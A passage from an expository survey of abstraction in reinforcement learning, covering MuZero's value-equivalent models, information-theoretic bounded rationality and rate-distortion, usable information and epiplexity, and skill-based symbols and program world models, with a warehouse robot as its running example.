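$$\mathcal L=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell_r(\hat r_k,r_{t+k})+\ell_v(\hat v_k,z_{t+k})+\ell_p(\hat p_k,\pi_{t+k})\Big].$$

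Here $r$ is the recorded reward, $z$ is an estimate of the value based on later rewards, and $\pi$ gives the action probabilities that the search recommended. The loss has no term for predicting the next screen, so it doesn't train MuZero to represent a flickering lamp. Grimm regards value equivalence as the principle behind the success of MuZero and several earlier programs.

This training is limited because it covers only what the agent did. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested how well the learned model predicts the value of other behaviour. It sampled states from MuZero's own play and compared the model's values for different action sequences with the true values. The model's errors tended to be larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to take. This held across environments and stages of training, so the model becomes less reliable as a policy departs from the one that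 collected the data.

That is a problem for planning, since a search is meant to find something better than the current policy. MuZero's search stays mostly among actions to which the policy already gives high probability, where the model is more accurate. This probably reduces the problem, but it also limits how far a single search can improve on the policy. MuZero's record suggests that many small improvements can add up, but its model is unlikely to be accurate for a plan unlike anything the agent has tried.

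Abstraction can make such judgements worse. Suppose a warehouse has recorded how often parcels arrived undamaged by two routes:

| | Light parcels | Heavy parcels | All parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 90 per cent of 900 | 30 per cent of 100 | 84 per cent of 1,000 |
| Route 2 | 95 per cent of 100 | 40 per cent of 900 | 45.5 per cent of 1,000 |

Route 2 is better for both kinds of parcel, so an agent that merges states with the same best action will ignore weight. Its data then make Route 1 look almost twice as good, because the staff sent most of the light parcels on that route. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) therefore introduces separate conditions for ignoring details when an agent uses data from one policy to evaluate another.

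### Values the agent does not yet know

Most of these criteria depend on the values of actions, and an agent that knew the optimal values would not need an abstraction. Hutter raises this objection to his own groups, which depend on $Q^*$, because anyone who has $Q^*$ can read off the best action directly. The strictest criterion doesn't use long-run values, but it requires the true rewards and transition probabilities, which a learner doesn't have either. Jong and Stone observe that discovering structure of this kind is harder than learning a policy.

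An agent also can't judge an abstraction just by solving the problem it produces. If it merges all states into one, it can still solve the merged problem perfectly, and nothing in the solution reveals the mistake. Hutter proposes comparing each abstraction with a finer one. If the finer one gives two abstract states the same action values and the same best action, the agent can merge them. With unlimited data and at least one adequate abstraction among the candidates, an exhaustive search of this kind finds the coarsest one that is still exact, without checking whether the groups of states are Markov.

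With limited data, the comparisons become statistical tests. Andrew McCallum's U-Tree, an early example that Abel describes, tests which features of the history make a difference and builds its states from only those features. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) uses hypothesis tests to choose among candidate abstractions and gives a guarantee that holds for finite data.

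Such tests can require a great deal of experience. Suppose the total reward after a certain action has a standard deviation of 10 across attempts. To detect that a lamp changes the average by 1, using a threshold of two standard errors, the robot needs about 800 attempts with the lamp on and 800 with it off. A difference of 0.1 takes 80,000 of each. The difference of 0.00005 that guaranteed a loss of at most 1 per cent would take more than 300 billion of each.

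Testing one feature at a time can also miss features that matter. If a door opens only when exactly one of two random lamps is on, neither lamp alone helps predict whether the door will open. To find this rule among 20 lamps, the robot would have to test all 190 pairs. If the rule involved three lamps, there would be 1,140 combinations to test.

Some learners reduce the work by getting the abstraction from other problems. Jong and Stone suggest discovering it in easy problems, where a good policy is quick to learn, and then using it in hard ones. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* measures the benefit of this by how much sooner the agent solves the new problem. The transfer works only if the same details are irrelevant in both problems.

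Dipendra Misra and colleagues, whose work Abel also summarises, don't use values at all. They merge observations that come from the same earlier states and lead to the same later ones. An agent can learn which observations to merge without knowing any rewards, and it would merge those that differ only in the random lamps. But it would still distinguish the readings of a wall clock, because each leads to a different next reading.

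MuZero learns the values and the abstraction together. It trains its hidden states on early value estimates that are mostly guesses, but it keeps its recorded experience and can train on it again as the estimates improve. An agent that stored only its abstract states could not recover a distinction it had dropped by mistake. Even so, rewards provide little information per step, especially in games where the agent seldom scores. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* therefore introduces EfficientZero, a more data-efficient successor that also learns to predict its own features of the next screen. This gives it a training signal at every step, but also brings back some of the pressure to represent clocks.

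## How can an agent trade detail against the cost of using it?

The warehouse robot loses nothing by ignoring the random lamps, because they never affect its deliveries. Most details are harder to judge. Reading the battery in 100 levels instead of 4 might save an occasional trip to the charger, but the robot would then have 10,000 combinations of position and battery level to learn about instead of 400. To decide whether to keep such a detail, the agent needs an exchange rate between value and detail, which information theory provides by measuring detail in bits.

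### A price for departing from the default

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, start with an agent that has a default policy $p_0$, which it follows if it doesn't deliberate. Deliberation lets the agent choose different probabilities $p$, but it pays for the departure. It maximises

$$F(p)=\sum_a p(a)\,U(a)-\frac1\beta\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}.$$

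The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the default. Each unit of divergence carries a penalty of $1/\beta$, so the penalty for deliberation is small when $\beta$ is large.

To find the best policy, define

$$p^*(a)=\frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $U(a)=\frac1\beta\big[\ln\frac{p^*(a)}{p_0(a)}+\ln Z\big]$. Substituting this into $F$ leaves

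$$F(p)=\frac1\beta\ln Z-\frac1\beta\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p^*(a)}.$$

The last sum is the divergence of $p$ from $p^*$, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are equal. The best policy is therefore $p^*$, which multiplies each default probability by $e^{\beta U(a)}$ and rescales.

Suppose one action is worth 1, another is worth 0, and the default is to toss a fair coin:

| $\beta$ | Probability of the better action | Divergence in bits |
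|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.94 |

The first 0.16 bits raise the expected utility by 0.23, while the last 0.47 bits in the table raise it by only 0.11. A good default also reduces the need for deliberation. If the agent picks the better action 90 per cent of the time by habit, setting $\beta=1$ raises that to 96 per cent.

The theory does not determine $\beta$. A designer might derive it from the price of memory or energy, but a psychologist who fits it to behaviour can explain almost any degree of error. The same problem arises when the costs in resource-rational analysis are fitted to behaviour.

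The formula $\frac1\beta\ln Z$ can also describe how an agent values an outcome it doesn't control. If a gamble pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, the formula gives 0.5 as $\beta$ approaches zero, 0.86 for $\beta=5$ and 0.14 for $\beta=-5$. It approaches the best payoff as $\beta\to\infty$ and the worst as $\beta\to-\infty$. Ortega and colleagues use a different $\beta$ for each uncertain event in a plan, which makes ordinary expected-utility planning and planning against an opponent special cases of one rule.

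### Choosing without comparing

An agent can follow this rule without computing the utility of every option. It samples a candidate from the default policy and accepts it with probability $e^{\beta(U-U^*)}$, where $U^*$ is an aspiration level, usually the highest utility attainable in principle. If it rejects the candidate, it samples another. The accepted candidates follow $p^*$ exactly.

Ortega and colleagues simulated this on a million policies whose utilities are the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. A random policy has an average utility of 1/3. With $\beta=10$, the agent inspects about 19 policies and gets a utility of about 0.89. With $\beta=100$, it inspects about 200 and gets 0.99. Searching a billion policies with the same spread of utilities would take no longer.

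The saving comes from accepting less than the maximum rather than from this particular rule. An agent that inspects 19 random policies and takes the best one gets an average of 0.90. The acceptance rule has the advantage of judging each candidate separately, so many processors can work at once without comparing results. But the agent has to know the aspiration level in advance, which is often unrealistic.

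### When is a distinction worth making?

So far the agent faces a single situation. If the state $s$ varies, it needs a policy $p(a\mid s)$, and the divergence measures how strongly the agent adapts its action to the state. The cheapest default is the average of its policy over all states. With this default, the average divergence equals the *mutual information* $I(S;A)$, the number of bits that the action carries about the state. The agent then maximises

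$$\mathbb E[U(S,A)]-\frac1\beta\,I(S;A).$$

This is a problem in *rate-distortion theory*, which Claude Shannon developed to find out how far one can compress a message if the receiver tolerates some errors. The *rate* is the number of bits kept about the original, and the *distortion* is the harm that the errors do. For an agent, the distortion $d(s,a)$ is the value it loses by taking $a$ instead of the best action in state $s$. The fewest bits that keep the average loss at or below $D$ are

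$$R(D)=\min_{p(a\mid s)\,:\,\mathbb E[d(S,A)]\le D} I(S;A).$$

For example, suppose one parcel in ten is fragile and should go by lift, while the others should go by conveyor. The right choice earns 1 and the wrong one 0. If $\beta$ is below $\ln 9\approx2.2$, the best policy is to send everything by conveyor and lose 0.1 per parcel on average. Above that point the robot begins to distinguish fragile parcels. At $\beta=5$ it uses 0.41 bits per parcel and missorts 0.7 per cent of them. The value of $\beta$ thus determines which states the robot merges, and a distinction that would improve its choices may not be worth the information it requires.

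Abel applies this idea to tasks with many steps, using a demonstrator whose behaviour the agent should match. His objective is to find the abstraction $\phi$ that minimises

$$|S_\phi|+\beta\,\mathbb E\big[V^{E}(s)-V^{\phi}(s)\big],$$

where $|S_\phi|$ is the number of abstract states, $V^E$ is the demonstrator's value and $V^\phi$ is the agent's. His algorithm replaces the number of states with their entropy, the average number of bits needed to record which one the agent is in. It replaces the lost value with the divergence between the two policies.

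He tested the algorithm on an 11-by-11 grid divided by walls into four rooms. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. If all cells are grouped into a single abstract state, the agent's value is about 0.45 lower than the demonstrator's, but with two abstract states it does almost as well. At $\beta=1$, one run produced four abstract states, which correspond roughly to the four directions in which the demonstrator moves.

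The best amount of detail also depended on how long the agent could learn. With 100 episodes, a standard learning algorithm did best on the abstraction for $\beta=1$. With 1,000 episodes, the same algorithm eventually did better without abstraction than with any of the abstractions. An agent with little experience should therefore accept more distortion than one with a lot.

Abel also gives a bound to justify measuring distortion by the difference between policies. If the average divergence is $k$, the average loss in value is at most $\sqrt{2k}$ times the highest possible value. This bound appears to be wrong for long tasks. Suppose the demonstrator earns 1 per step forever by taking a safe action, and the agent does the same except that it takes a fatal action with probability 0.02 at each step. The divergence is about 0.03 bits, so by the bound the loss should be at most 24 per cent. With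 $\gamma=0.99$, the agent loses about 66 per cent. The proof leaves out the losses from later deviations, although the risk recurs at every step. The experiments don't depend on the bound, but they do need a competent demonstrator to begin with.

### Which facts are worth learning?

*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) applies the same trade-off to an agent that has to learn its environment. Its example is a world of many separate tasks that run at the same time, where task $n$ gives a reward of at most $1/n$ per step. An agent that tries to learn the whole world spends time on thousands of tasks that give almost no reward. A sensible agent would learn the first few and ignore the rest.

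In this version, the rate is the information the agent's target model $\tilde M$ contains about the true environment $M^*$. The distortion is the largest squared difference between the Bellman updates of the two models. If the distortion is zero, the models are value equivalent in the sense of the previous section. Before each episode, the agent draws a possible environment from its current beliefs, compresses it as far as a distortion limit of $D$ allows, and follows the policy that is optimal in the compressed version.

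Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the expected total loss compared with the optimal policy is at most

$$\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,K\,R(D)}+2KH\sqrt D.$$

The first term is the loss while learning the simplified model, and the second is the loss from simplifying it. $\bar\Gamma$ limits how much reward the agent gives up for each unit of information it gains. Suppose the agent has 10,000 episodes of 10 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, and $\bar\Gamma$ is 100. If the full model contains 10,000 units of information, the first term is 100,000, the maximum total reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. If allowing a distortion of 0.0001 reduces the information to 100 units, the two terms are 10,000 and 2,000.

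The bound can also start from a capacity of $R$ bits and give the smallest loss that an agent with this capacity can achieve, which is closer to a designer's situation. But it assumes that $\bar\Gamma$ is finite, which Arumugam and Van Roy leave for later work to prove. The algorithm also updates its beliefs about the complete environment after each episode and compresses only the model it acts on. An agent too small to represent its world could not hold those beliefs, so the theory specifies what the agent should pursue but not how to do so within its memory.

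### Maps whose resolution depends on $\beta$

A planner for robots comes closer to a working system. Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Abstractions for Planning in Agents with Computational Constraints*, begin with a grid in which each cell has a probability of containing an obstacle. The planner can merge a square of four cells into one block, then merge four such blocks into a larger one, and so on. For each value of $\beta$, it finds the map that maximises

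$$I(Z;Y)-\frac1\beta I(Z;X),$$

where $X$ is a cell of the original grid, $Z$ is the block that contains it, and $Y$ is whether the cell is occupied. At low $\beta$ the whole map is one block. As $\beta$ rises, the planner divides the blocks that mix free and occupied cells. It then searches for the cheapest path across the blocks. Larsson and colleagues suggest raising $\beta$ with the time available, so that an interrupted robot always has a plan.

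On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, averaged over 200 random pairs of start and goal, the planner found its first feasible path when the map had 15 to 18 per cent as many blocks as the grid has cells, or roughly 2,500 to 2,900 blocks. A path counted as feasible if every cell in its blocks had at most a 50 per cent chance of being occupied. Finding this path took less time than searching the full grid, even including the time to build the map. On a grid of 512 by 512 cells, planning on the coarser map remained faster until it had about 65 per cent as many blocks as the grid has cells. The advantage can disappear on small maps, because building the map requires examining every cell.

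Larsson and colleagues prove that adding detail to the map never raises the cost of the best path. This useful guarantee depends on their definition of path cost, in which crossing a block costs as much as visiting every cell inside it. For a free block of 4 by 4 cells, the planner counts 16 cells, although a robot can cross it in four steps. Part of the improvement with finer maps therefore comes from correcting this overestimate rather than from finding a better route. The map also shows obstacles in detail everywhere, including regions the robot will never enter.

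### The obstacles people notice

People seem to be more selective. Mark Ho and colleagues, in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022), proposed that a person planning a route chooses which obstacles to think about. A simplified representation $c$ has the value

$$U(\pi_c)-|c|,$$

where $\pi_c$ is the plan the person would make with it, $U$ is how well that plan works in the real maze, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles it includes. If each step of the route costs 1, it is worth thinking about an obstacle only if overlooking it would make the route more than one step longer.

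The experimenters had people move a dot through 12 mazes of 11 by 11 cells, each with fixed walls in the centre and seven other obstacles, which allow $2^7=128$ possible representations. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of particular obstacles. In other experiments, the obstacles disappeared once the participant started to move, or participants had to recall where an obstacle had been. Another version hid the obstacles until the participant moved the mouse over them, to measure attention directly.

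People were more aware of the obstacles that were worth including according to the model, remembered them better and looked at them longer. The relationship remained when the researchers accounted for simpler explanations, such as how close an obstacle was to the route. These results are good evidence that people adapt their picture of a problem to the plan they need. They don't explain how people do it, because the model evaluates a representation by checking its plan against the full maze, and a person who had already done that wouldn't need the simplification.

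### Bits are not computing time

Ho and colleagues' model measures cost by counting obstacles, and the other theories measure it in bits. Neither measure includes the computation needed to reach a decision. Suppose a robot sees a 2,000-digit number and should turn left if the number's smallest prime factor ends in 1, and right otherwise. The robot's action carries at most one bit of information about the number, but working out that bit may be far beyond any computer.

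Mutual information also does not change if someone rewrites the states in a reversible code:

$$I(f(S);A)=I(S;A)\qquad\text{for every reversible }f.$$

An encrypted map therefore contains as many bits about which turn to take as a plain one. Under the theories of the previous sections, a robot would incur the same penalty for using either map, even if it would need a billion years to break the code.

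Bits measure the effort of deciding only for a given search method. Defenders of the theory can point out that bits and work are related in the random search described above. But suppose an agent must pick one particular item from a million, which takes about 20 bits of divergence from an even default. If it can only guess and check, it needs about half a million inspections on average. If the items are in order and the agent knows what it is looking for, it can halve the list repeatedly and finish in 20 comparisons. The number of bits is the same in both cases, but the work differs by a factor of 25,000.

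Information theory measures how many bits it takes to store or send a description, which matters for an agent limited by its memory or sensors. If the agent is limited by computation, the measure of information has to depend on what the agent can compute.

### Information that a given predictor can use

Yilun Xu and colleagues took this approach in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They choose a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors, such as all linear models or all networks of a certain size, and measure how much an input $X$ helps the best predictor in that family:

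$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E[-\log f(Y)]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E[-\log f(Y\mid X)].$$

The first term is the lowest loss without the input, and the second is the lowest loss with it. Their difference is *$\mathcal V$-information*, which equals mutual information if the family contains every possible predictor.

The door from the previous section opens only when exactly one of two random lamps is on. Together the lamps determine whether the door opens, so their mutual information with the door is one bit. Their $\mathcal V$-information is zero for a linear predictor, since no weighted sum of the lamps predicts better than a coin toss. A network with one hidden layer can use the full bit. The linear predictor can use it too if another program computes whether exactly one lamp is on and displays the answer. Computation can therefore increase usable information,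 although it cannot increase mutual information.

$\mathcal V$-information is fairly easy to measure by training one predictor with the input and another without it, then comparing their losses on new data. If the losses are 0.2 bits and 1 bit, the input provides about 0.8 usable bits. The estimate may be too low if training misses the best predictor that uses the input. Xu and colleagues prove that a limited sample gives a reliable estimate when the family of predictors is suitably restricted.

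The measure treats a predictor as either allowed or forbidden. It doesn't distinguish an allowed predictor that runs quickly from one that barely meets the limit, and it doesn't count how much the agent has to learn before it can use the information.

### Structure and apparent randomness

The amount to learn is the subject of *epiplexity*, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, introduced. They consider programs $P$ that assign probabilities to data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and pick the one that gives the shortest total description:

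$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb E\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}.$$

The epiplexity of the data is the length of this program, $|P^*|$, and measures the structure an observer with that much time can extract. The remaining term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the observer has the program. It measures what still looks random. A repeating pattern has little of either. Coin flips have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any other program.

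The division depends on the observer. A pseudorandom generator turns a short secret seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. A million-bit output from a 256-bit seed has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, since the seed determines the whole output. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, the entropy of such outputs is close to their full length and the epiplexity is close to constant. The result applies as the seed length grows and assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

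An observer with less computing power may also find more structure to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, an observer with unlimited time needs only the short rule and the starting pattern. An observer that cannot simulate every step can still predict much by learning which shapes appear, how they move and what happens when they collide. The best program for this observer may be much longer than the rule that generated the data.

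Nobody can search all programs within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method is a heuristic for separating structure from noise. It takes the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss starts at 10 bits per token and falls in a straight line to 4 over a million tokens, the area is 3 million bits. A more rigorous method trains one network on data that another generates and adds up the divergences between their predictions. It gives an explicit code for the trained network but takes more effort to calculate. The simpler estimate is usually larger, though the two often rank data sets similarly.

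They report that epiplexity correlates with how well networks perform on tasks unlike their training data, but stress that it does not guarantee good performance on any particular task. The measure does not depend on the agent's goals. A warehouse whose lamps displayed an intricate but learnable pattern would have higher epiplexity than one with random lamps, but neither set of lamps would help the agent make deliveries.

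### Counting the work directly

*From Grind to Grasp* separates the length of a description from the work of using it. An output's *computational depth* is the least work needed to produce it from a description close to the shortest possible. Its *work-bounded complexity* is the length of the shortest description that produces it within a given budget of work. The rules of chess plus an instruction to search exhaustively are a short description of perfect endgame play, but using them takes enormous work. A table that lists the right move for every endgame position is much longer but takes almost no work to use. With a small budget, only the table is usable, so the work-bounded complexity is high.

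A computer can in principle calculate work-bounded complexity by running every program in order of length until one produces the output within the budget. The number of programs doubles with each extra bit, so this is feasible only for very short programs. Computational depth is even harder to calculate because it also depends on the length of the shortest description with no time limit, which is incomputable.

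The paper's measure of capability, *grasp*, is easier to estimate. It is the performance a system can reach at each budget of work, given a fixed amount of outside information about the task. An experimenter can plot a language model's score against the tokens it uses or the money it costs, though both are only proxies for work and depend on the implementation. The same test for the robot would compare its deliveries with 4 battery levels and with 100, given equal computing time, including the work of building each map. The robot might do better with 100 levels on a large budget and with 4 on a small one, in which case neither description is better for every machine.

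## How can one agent form abstractions for many different tasks?

Whether 4 battery levels are better than 100 depends on the task as well as the machine, and so far the warehouse robot has had only one task. Suppose its owner now asks it which of the 20 lamps are lit. The description with 400 states loses nothing on deliveries, but it records only position and battery level, so the robot has to guess, and it will get all 20 lamps right about once in a million attempts. A description of only the lamps would be ideal for this task but useless for deliveries. A description that contains everything works for both tasks, but it has 419 million states.

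### Rich senses and simple tasks

*On the necessity of abstraction* (Konidaris, 2019) describes a dilemma for any generally intelligent agent. Without rich senses and a wide range of movements, many tasks are impossible for the agent. But many tasks are feasible only if it uses a much simpler description suited to the particular task.

His example is chess, which AlphaZero learned to play superbly in about four hours by playing against itself. Its input was an 8-by-8 array in which each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, which takes at most 237 bits, and its actions were the legal moves. A robot at a real chessboard sees a colour image, which takes 24 million bits at one megapixel, and can act only by moving its joints. It has to recognise the same position from any angle, in any light and with any style of pieces. AlphaZero's designers gave it the abstract board and moves,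 which is reasonable for a chess program, but nobody can supply such abstractions in advance for every task a general-purpose agent might meet.

Konidaris argues that neural networks that learn to act directly from pixels probably form their own abstraction, even though no one gives them one. The choice of action depends only on the network's last layer, so the earlier layers have to turn the image into a description that is useful for acting.

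Shanahan and Mitchell focus more on what carries over from one task to the next. They imagine a five-year-old who has formed the concept of a journey from trips to nursery and to the shops. When she has to fetch a ring from a distant castle in a computer game, she looks for a means of transport. The two views are compatible because a new description for each task can still be made of familiar parts.

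The effort of finding an abstraction also matters. Abel requires an abstraction to preserve near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn, and reduce the time needed for planning or learning. If an abstraction takes 50 hours to find and saves 2 hours per task, it is worth finding only if the agent will use it in more than 25 tasks.

### How skills determine which details matter

An agent can simplify its actions as well as its states. An *option* is a reusable skill that the agent treats as a single action. It has three parts: a set $I_o$ of states in which it can start, a policy $\pi_o$ that controls the agent while it runs, and a probability $\beta_o(s)$ of stopping in each state $s$. The warehouse robot's recharging skill, for example, can start in any state where the robot has enough battery to reach the charger. Its policy drives the robot there, and the skill stops when the battery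 is full.

*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) argues that an agent's skills determine which distinctions between states it needs. It compares three robots that must fetch a key and open a lock. Two move on grids, one small and one large, and the third is a real machine with cameras and joints. Once all three have skills for approaching the key, picking it up, approaching the lock and opening it, they can plan with the same four yes-or-no facts: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. The real robot's task is still harder, but the difficulty is now in learning the skills.

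The facts an agent needs to know depend on its skills, even in the same room. A robot that can drive to the middle of each wall needs to know which wall it is at, while one that follows walls until it reaches a corner or a door needs to know which corner or door it has reached.

Suppose the warehouse robot has three skills: driving to the shelves, driving to the loading bay, and driving to the charger and recharging. Each skill ends in a particular place, so only 3 of the 100 positions matter for planning. With 4 battery levels, that makes 12 states instead of 400. These states leave out the lamps because no skill's start or result depends on them.

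### Turning skills into symbols

Konidaris and colleagues derive the necessary distinctions from the question a planner has to answer, which is whether the agent can be certain of completing a given sequence of skills. Let $Z_0$ be the set of states in which the agent might start. After skill $o_i$ it could be in any state of

$$Z_i=\{s' : P(s'\mid s,o_i)>0\ \text{for some } s\in Z_{i-1}\}.$$

The plan $o_1,\dots,o_n$ is certain to be executable exactly when

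$$Z_{i-1}\subseteq I_{o_i}\qquad\text{for every } i=1,\dots,n.$$

A plan can fail even if the sets overlap. For example, the robot can't always plug in after driving to the charger if the drive sometimes leaves it a little too far away.

An agent can therefore evaluate every plan if it can represent the set of states where each skill can start and work out the set where each skill can end. These sets are also necessary for evaluating every possible plan, because any other correct test would have to express the same conditions. An agent with a single task may need fewer distinctions. A *symbol* is a name for such a set, together with a test of whether the current state belongs to it.

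The sets of possible results can be arbitrarily complicated, but they are simple if a skill always ends in the same set of states, wherever it starts. The agent then only has to check, for each pair of skills, whether the first always ends where the second can start. Ten skills require 100 checks. These checks produce a graph, and the agent plans by finding a path through it, without using the sensor data again.

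Many skills change only part of the world; opening a cupboard, for example, does not move the cooler. The agent can predict the outcome of such a skill by combining its usual effect on the variables it changes with the existing values of the others. If the effect depends on the starting state, the agent can sometimes split the skill into several. "Go through the door in front of you" leads to different rooms, but the agent can predict the result if it treats going through each door as a separate skill. The warehouse robot could likewise split driving to the shelves into separate skills for different battery levels.

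Real skills sometimes fail, so a second version of the method replaces sets with probability distributions and calculates each plan's chance of success and expected reward. Konidaris and colleagues tested it on a computer game in which a player collects a key and a treasure. The agent learned 30 symbols and 345 rules, then found plans of up to 42 skills in less than a fifth of a second. Many of the rules described places the player could never reach, but they did not harm the agent's plans.

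### A robot moves a bottle

Konidaris and colleagues also tested the method on a two-armed robot called Anathema Device. Its room contained a cupboard, a cooler, a bottle and a switch for a light inside the cupboard. The robot had to move the bottle from one container to the other. It could not open or close a container while holding the bottle, and the open cupboard door blocked the switch. When the light was on, it was too bright for the robot to see into the cupboard.

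The researchers supplied ten skills by hand: two for driving, four for opening and closing the containers, two for the switch, and two for picking up and putting down the bottle. They attached printed markers to help the skills find handles and other objects. They also chose which skills the robot should practise, for a total of 167 executions, and gave it a simple memory for parts of the room it could not see. A standard compression method reduced the robot's depth images to 15 numbers. With its position, direction and joint angles, each state was described by 30 numbers.

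The robot used this data to learn its own symbols and 12 rules for what the skills require and do. A standard planner then found plans for the two tasks in 5 and 4 milliseconds. Processing the images during execution took much longer, sometimes up to 45 seconds. The plans accounted for problems several steps ahead. To move the bottle into the cupboard, the robot first opened the cooler, turned off the light and opened the cupboard before going back to pick up the bottle.

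Some of the learned probabilities were wrong:

| What the rules predicted | Probability | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the cooler fails | 8 per cent | A real failure: the lid bounced shut once in 13 attempts |
| Driving to the cupboard flips the light switch | 4 per cent | An error from compressing the images |
| Turning the light on fails | 14 per cent | Inaccurate generalisation |
| Turning the light off fails | 24 per cent | Inaccurate generalisation |

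Multiplying the learned probabilities for the steps in the first plan gives less than a 50% chance that every step would work the first time. But the robot checked its symbols and made a new plan after every action, so it could repeat a step that failed.

The experiment is good evidence that a robot can learn a useful description once it has suitable skills, but it does not show that a robot can find those skills. According to Konidaris, even a very simple version of that problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Badly chosen skills can also slow learning down. Many methods use a rule of thumb to choose skills, such as treating doorways as useful places to reach because many shortest paths pass through them. Skills also need to be reliable, because if each one works 95 per cent of the time, a plan of 20 skills works only 36 per cent of the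 time.

The dilemma therefore now concerns skills rather than states. The warehouse robot's three driving skills produce no symbols for lamps, so a planner that uses only the symbols from these skills cannot represent the goal of reporting which lamps are lit. The robot would first need a skill or a goal that depends on the lamps.

### Models that predict only some features

An agent can also keep many small models, each of which predicts only part of what will happen. Erik Talvitie and Satinder Singh, who studied such *partial models* in 2011, use the example of three-card monte, in which a dealer moves three face-down cards around and the player has to follow one of them. A model that tracks this card needs only three states. It takes the dealer's swaps as inputs but doesn't predict them, since that might require a detailed model of the dealer.

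The warehouse robot could have one model with 400 states for its position and battery, and 20 models with two states each for the lamps. That is 440 states to learn about instead of 419 million. It would use the first model for deliveries and the others to forecast the lamps.

This works if the lamps are independent. Suppose instead that two of them share a switch, so that exactly one is always lit. Each model correctly gives its lamp a 50 per cent chance of being lit. Multiplying the models' probabilities gives a 25 per cent chance that both lamps are dark, which never happens. A single model of both lamps would be right, but the agent has to find out which features to model together.

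A model that predicts little may still have to remember a lot. If a lamp lights up only after the robot has visited 12 particular positions in the right order, a model that predicts only the lamp has to keep track of the whole route.

### World models in the form of programs

The symbols Anathema learned apply to one room. Konidaris and colleagues point out that in an office building, their robot would have to practise picking up every object in every place. With 20 objects and 10 places, there are 200 combinations. A program can cover them all with one rule, for example that picking up any object within reach puts it in the gripper.

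Language models can now write such programs. In 2025, Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model translate a game's written rules and some recorded play into Python code, which a search program then used for planning. They tested this method on ten games, including four they had invented. In nine of the ten games, it played at least as well as the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro did when choosing moves itself. But the agent was given written rules, which an agent in an unfamiliar world would not have.

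Zaid Khan and colleagues removed this help in the same year. Their system, OneLife, has only one life to explore and learn a survival game without instructions. It writes many small rules, each with a condition for when it applies. It did better than a strong competing method in 16 of 23 test scenarios. Also in 2025, Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues combined many small programs to model the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from a few observations. These programs received object positions rather than pixels.

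GPT-6 Astra also wrote programs to model the ARC-AGI-3 games, but its scores came from runs in other harnesses, so they don't show how much the programs helped.

One weakness of program-form models is that a program can agree with everything the agent has recorded and still be wrong. If a door happened to be open on all 50 of the robot's visits, a program in which the door is always open matches every record, even if the door is sometimes closed.

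The other weakness is that an agent can use a rule about lamps only if something has identified the lamps in the image. Shanahan and Mitchell raise this objection to older methods that find analogies between diagrams of objects and relations. These methods start after a separate module has divided the world into objects, but the best division may depend on what the agent wants to compare. Much of the abstraction is therefore done before the program-writing starts.

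### Summaries that any agent could translate

Skills, partial models and programs depend on what the agent can do or what it chose to predict. Some researchers instead look for summaries that are natural because of how the world is structured, whatever the task. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts can be translated into another's. A *latent variable* is something not directly observed that a model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of a coin.

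Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

The first condition, *mediation*, requires $\Lambda$ to account for everything the two observations have in common. The second, *redundancy*, requires each observation on its own to reveal $\Lambda$. For example, either of two distant portions of a gas in equilibrium reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion provide no information about the details of the other.

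If Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's satisfies mediation, Alice can compute hers from his. Given the value of Bob's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent by mediation, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. But by redundancy those two are always equal. A quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, so Bob's variable determines Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could choose either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable must be computable from anything Bob might choose, it must be computable from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

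If the conditions hold only approximately, so do the theorems. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then repeats this. If every bias is equally likely, the two results agree about 98 per cent of the time, so each batch almost determines the result of the other. The coin's bias therefore almost determines each result as well.

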